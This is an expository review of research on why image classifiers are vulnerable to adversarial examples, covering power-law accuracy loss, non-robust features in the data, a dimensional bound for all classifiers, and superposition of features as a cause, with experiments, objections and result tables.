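Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured how quickly accuracy falls as the perturbation budget ε grows from zero. They tested linear classifiers, small networks for MNIST, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and large ImageNet networks, some of them adversarially trained. In every case, for small ε, the loss of accuracy under FGSM or PGD was proportional to εᴮ, with B between 0.9 and 1.3, so doubling the budget roughly doubled the loss. The same relationship held for a network that had memorised MNIST images with randomly shuffled labels, so it does not depend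 on learning anything true about the digits.

Their explanation starts from the gap between the two highest logits. An attack succeeds once it closes this gap, so the budget ε it needs is roughly the gap divided by the rate at which the attack closes it. Very small gaps are about as common as slightly larger ones, so the number of fooled images grows in proportion to ε. For example, if 2% of images have a gap below 0.1, about 4% have a gap below 0.2. Logits drawn independently at random produce the same pattern of gaps.

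Cubuk and colleagues conclude that neither the depth of networks nor the high dimension of images explains why adversarial examples are so common. Their power law is too general to support this conclusion, because almost any classifier with some images close to its boundary will have an exponent near 1. The practical difference between classifiers is in the coefficient A. A model that loses 2ε of accuracy and one that loses 0.02ε have the same exponent, but the second can withstand a change a hundred times as large for the same loss. Depth, dimension and architecture could all affect A.

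Cubuk and colleagues also tried to widen the gaps between logits with a penalty that made the network more confident. This improved robustness when the attack used the network's own gradients, but did not significantly improve it against adversarial examples transferred from another network. Defensive distillation had a similar weakness, because logits can grow without moving the decision boundary.

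The same paper used an algorithm to search for robust architectures. The algorithm proposed thousands of small networks, trained each briefly on a mixture of clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, and used their accuracy under FGSM to guide its next proposals. Among 9,360 networks from one search, robustness was only weakly related to the number of weights but strongly related to clean accuracy. Even so, the networks with more than 85% clean accuracy differed by up to 22 percentage points in accuracy under attack.

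A second search trained its candidate designs on PGD examples. Its best design had 17% higher accuracy under PGD than one the same method had found by searching only for clean accuracy, and it had fewer weights (3.5 million compared with 4.9 million). It also matched the hardened network of Mądry and colleagues under PGD, at 50.1% against 50.0%, and was 5.9 points more accurate on clean images. Both PGD figures are probably too high, because the comparison used Mądry and colleagues' result for a seven-step attack, and a longer attack had lowered their network's accuracy further. The search supports the claim that architecture affects the degree of vulnerability, even though all of these models follow the same law.

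### Useful features that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks share adversarial examples because they learn the same fragile patterns from the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is

- useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive
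- robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the most harmful permitted change to every x.

A useful non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second, because the attacker can make it indicate the wrong class on average.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. In class 1, the first number averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01. In class −1, the averages have the opposite signs. After scaling, the two features have usefulness scores of 0.71 and 0.995. If the attacker can change each number by 0.2, the first score falls to 0.57 and the second to −0.995.

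A classifier that uses only the first number is right 84% of the time, while one that uses the second is almost always right. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours the second number. To withstand the attack, a classifier must ignore that number, which lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. In this example the trade-off comes from the data, so it applies to any architecture.

The data do not always cause adversarial vulnerability on their own. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a dataset on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate and fragile one. In that case, the data and the implicit bias of training are jointly responsible.

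### Two experiments that changed the data

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They assumed that an adversarially trained network responds mainly to robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the activations in that network's second-to-last layer matched those of the original. The new image kept the original's label, but any other features came from the unrelated image and so had no connection with the label.

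They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. It had good accuracy on both clean and attacked images from the original test set, though less than the adversarially trained network. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter, the resulting classifier was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness.

Only the training images differed between these two classifiers, which is strong evidence against the claim that architecture alone produces the vulnerability. It is weaker evidence about where the fragile features come from, because the filter was adversarially trained. Its robustness may have passed to the new network through the images, much as a teacher's robustness passes through its outputs in robust distillation. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the images did not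 simply encode one network's weights.

The second experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training image, made a small adversarial change that caused an ordinary network to predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog but had the label "cat", so a person would have thought the whole dataset mislabelled.

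In one version they chose each wrong class at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a cat. They trained new networks on the relabelled images and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
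| Altered images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because a network that learned the visible shapes would have labeled dogs as cats and scored close to zero. The adversarial changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help identify real cats.

When this experiment used the ResNet-50 to make the adversarial changes, the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This would be expected if adversarial examples transfer because models share non-robust features. Architecture could still play a part, since some designs learned these features more readily than others.

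### Objections and replies

Gabriel Goh suggested that some visible, robust features might have leaked into the relabelled dataset. For example, an adversarial change towards "cat" might make an image very slightly more cat-like in ways that survive an attack. He found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. Leakage is a poor explanation for the results with the fixed rule, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

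Goh also objected to the definition of useful non-robust features. Under it, the sum of a useful robust feature and a fragile, uninformative one can count as both useful and non-robust, even though all its usefulness comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that a network trained on the relabelled images could not have learned to classify ordinary images from such features, so their experiments show more than the definition requires.

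Preetum Nakkiran objected that the theory does not explain every adversarial example. He constructed adversarial examples designed not to transfer between networks, and networks trained on them did not learn to classify normal images. These examples fooled one network without using any generally useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues agree that adversarial examples can have other causes, but argue that networks will stay vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and training does not discourage their use.

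That reply concedes that removing non-robust features might not remove every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that directly use these features from those that do not. It calls the second kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights.

### A limit for every classifier

The data could also make adversarial examples unavoidable. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a limit that applies to every classifier. They treated an image with n pixel values from 0 to 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. When n is large, nearly every point in the cube is close, compared with the cube's diagonal, to any region that fills at least half of it, as on the high-dimensional sphere in Daniely's proof. So if a classifier assigns a class no more than half of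 the cube, most points are close to one that it assigns to another class.

Real images are not spread evenly over the cube, so the theorem includes a number U, the highest probability density of the class relative to an even spread. A random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

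With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. For CIFAR-10 the cube's diagonal is about 55, so a distance of 1 is short.

For real images, however, U is very large. Even if the only restriction on a class were that each of its 3,072 values stayed within one half of the range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The theorem would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, which is enough to move every value by a third of the range. At the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the theorem applies only if U is below about 15. The theorem also assumes that the classifier must label every point in the cube, including meaningless noise.

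Shafahi and colleagues stress that the limit depends on how concentrated the images are. They proved that enlarging MNIST digits by repeating pixels does not change the limit relative to the size of the image. They also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs. Both tasks have ten classes and almost the same number of input values per image, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that this is largely because the photographs are more varied.

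People usually still recognise the altered images that fool networks, which suggests that a much more robust classifier is possible and that ordinary adversarial examples may not be inevitable. The theorem covers all classifiers, including people, so if natural images made errors unavoidable at a budget of 8/255, people should also have adversarial examples at that budget.

People's resistance to adversarial images made against networks is good evidence that the networks' errors on those images are avoidable, but it does not prove that human vision has no adversarial examples of its own. The correct label is usually whatever people see in the picture, so people are right almost by definition. Also, nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so people are tested only with a transfer attack, which is often a weak test.

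### More features than dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks are vulnerable because of how they store what they have learned. A layer with n units represents each image as n numbers, or a point in n dimensions. Many researchers think networks represent a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in this space, and read its strength by measuring how far the point lies in that direction. The directions of up to n features can all be at right angles, so that changing one feature doesn't affect the readings of the others, but with more than n features, some directions must overlap.

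*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane. The first two point along the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The third points along (0.71, −0.71), so it overlaps positively with the first and negatively with the second.

Suppose the network must choose the strongest feature, and an input has strengths of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The network stores the point (0.4, 0.6) and correctly chooses the second feature. An attacker raises the first strength to 0.45, lowers the second to 0.55, and raises the third from 0 to 0.07. The second feature is still the strongest, but the third adds 0.05 to the first reading and subtracts 0.05 from the second. The stored point becomes (0.5, 0.5), so the first two features tie, and any further push in the same direction produces an error.

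The attack has an ℓ2 length of 0.1. If the network had three dimensions and perpendicular directions, the attacker would have to make the first two strengths equal, which would take a length of 0.14. The correct answer would also be about to change at that point, so that network would have no adversarial examples.

Superposition usually does little harm because most features are absent from most inputs, and a network can learn to ignore weak activations. But an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once, which rarely happens in real data.

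### Testing superposition

In August 2025, Gorton and Lewis tested the idea by training 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension and became easier to attack. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the networks stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

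Making features rarer also changes the data on which the networks are tested, so this experiment does not isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should, if anything, have made the networks look more robust. They also ran the reverse experiment, using adversarial training at each level of rarity, which made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

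For real networks, they could test only this second direction. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18s that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations using a few directions from a much larger set. Gorton and Lewis expect the approximation to be worse when there is more superposition, and they found that it was better for the more robust networks.

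This shows that adversarial training changes the activations, but it doesn't show that superposition made the original networks fragile. The measure is also indirect. The activations of adversarially trained networks may be easier to reconstruct because these networks ignore some useful information. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network to test its effect on robustness.

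Stevinson and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in October 2025, came closer to such a test by changing the width of a layer. Their small networks received evidence for several classes and had to pick the class with the most, after passing everything through a narrow layer. When that layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attacks failed to produce a single adversarial example. With fewer dimensions than classes, accuracy under attack fell sharply:

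| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, but that can't explain the whole pattern, since eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1% while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%. The attacks also closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions. The evidence that superposition causes adversarial examples in these small networks is strong.

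A further experiment kept the network design fixed and changed the data. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, networks from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, so that neighbours often appeared together, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. Shared data can therefore produce shared adversarial examples by leading networks to arrange their features alike. This would explain transfer even if the features are not inherently fragile. In this account, a feature may be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

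The results for image classifiers are much less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of the attacks well (correlation 0.89), but the correlation was only 0.16 when it had ten.

With the wider layer, accuracy under PGD at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Relative to its clean accuracy, the wider network was slightly more fragile. If overlap in this layer were the main cause of the vulnerability, widening it should have made the network much more robust. Overlap between the classes therefore shaped the attacks but did not determine how often they succeeded. The experiment did not change earlier layers, so superposition there may still matter. Stevinson and colleagues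 say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

### Is superposition an architectural cause?

Superposition is partly architectural, in the sense that the designer chooses the width of each layer and width limits how many directions can be perpendicular. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable.

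But networks with the same architecture can have very different amounts of superposition, because width sets only the number of dimensions available. The data determine how many features are worth storing and which of them appear together, and training determines how many the network keeps. Gorton and Lewis reduced superposition through adversarial training without changing the width. Training can also leave dimensions unused. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened the weight decay on a transformer with 384 dimensions, the number it effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the overlaps predicted the attacks better.

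Superposition thus fits the claim that architecture affects the degree of vulnerability better than the claim that architecture alone causes it. Widening a network may not be a remedy, because a larger network may use the new dimensions to store more features. Stevinson and colleagues point to signs that this happens in large models, and wider networks have so far gained only a few points of robust accuracy under adversarial training.
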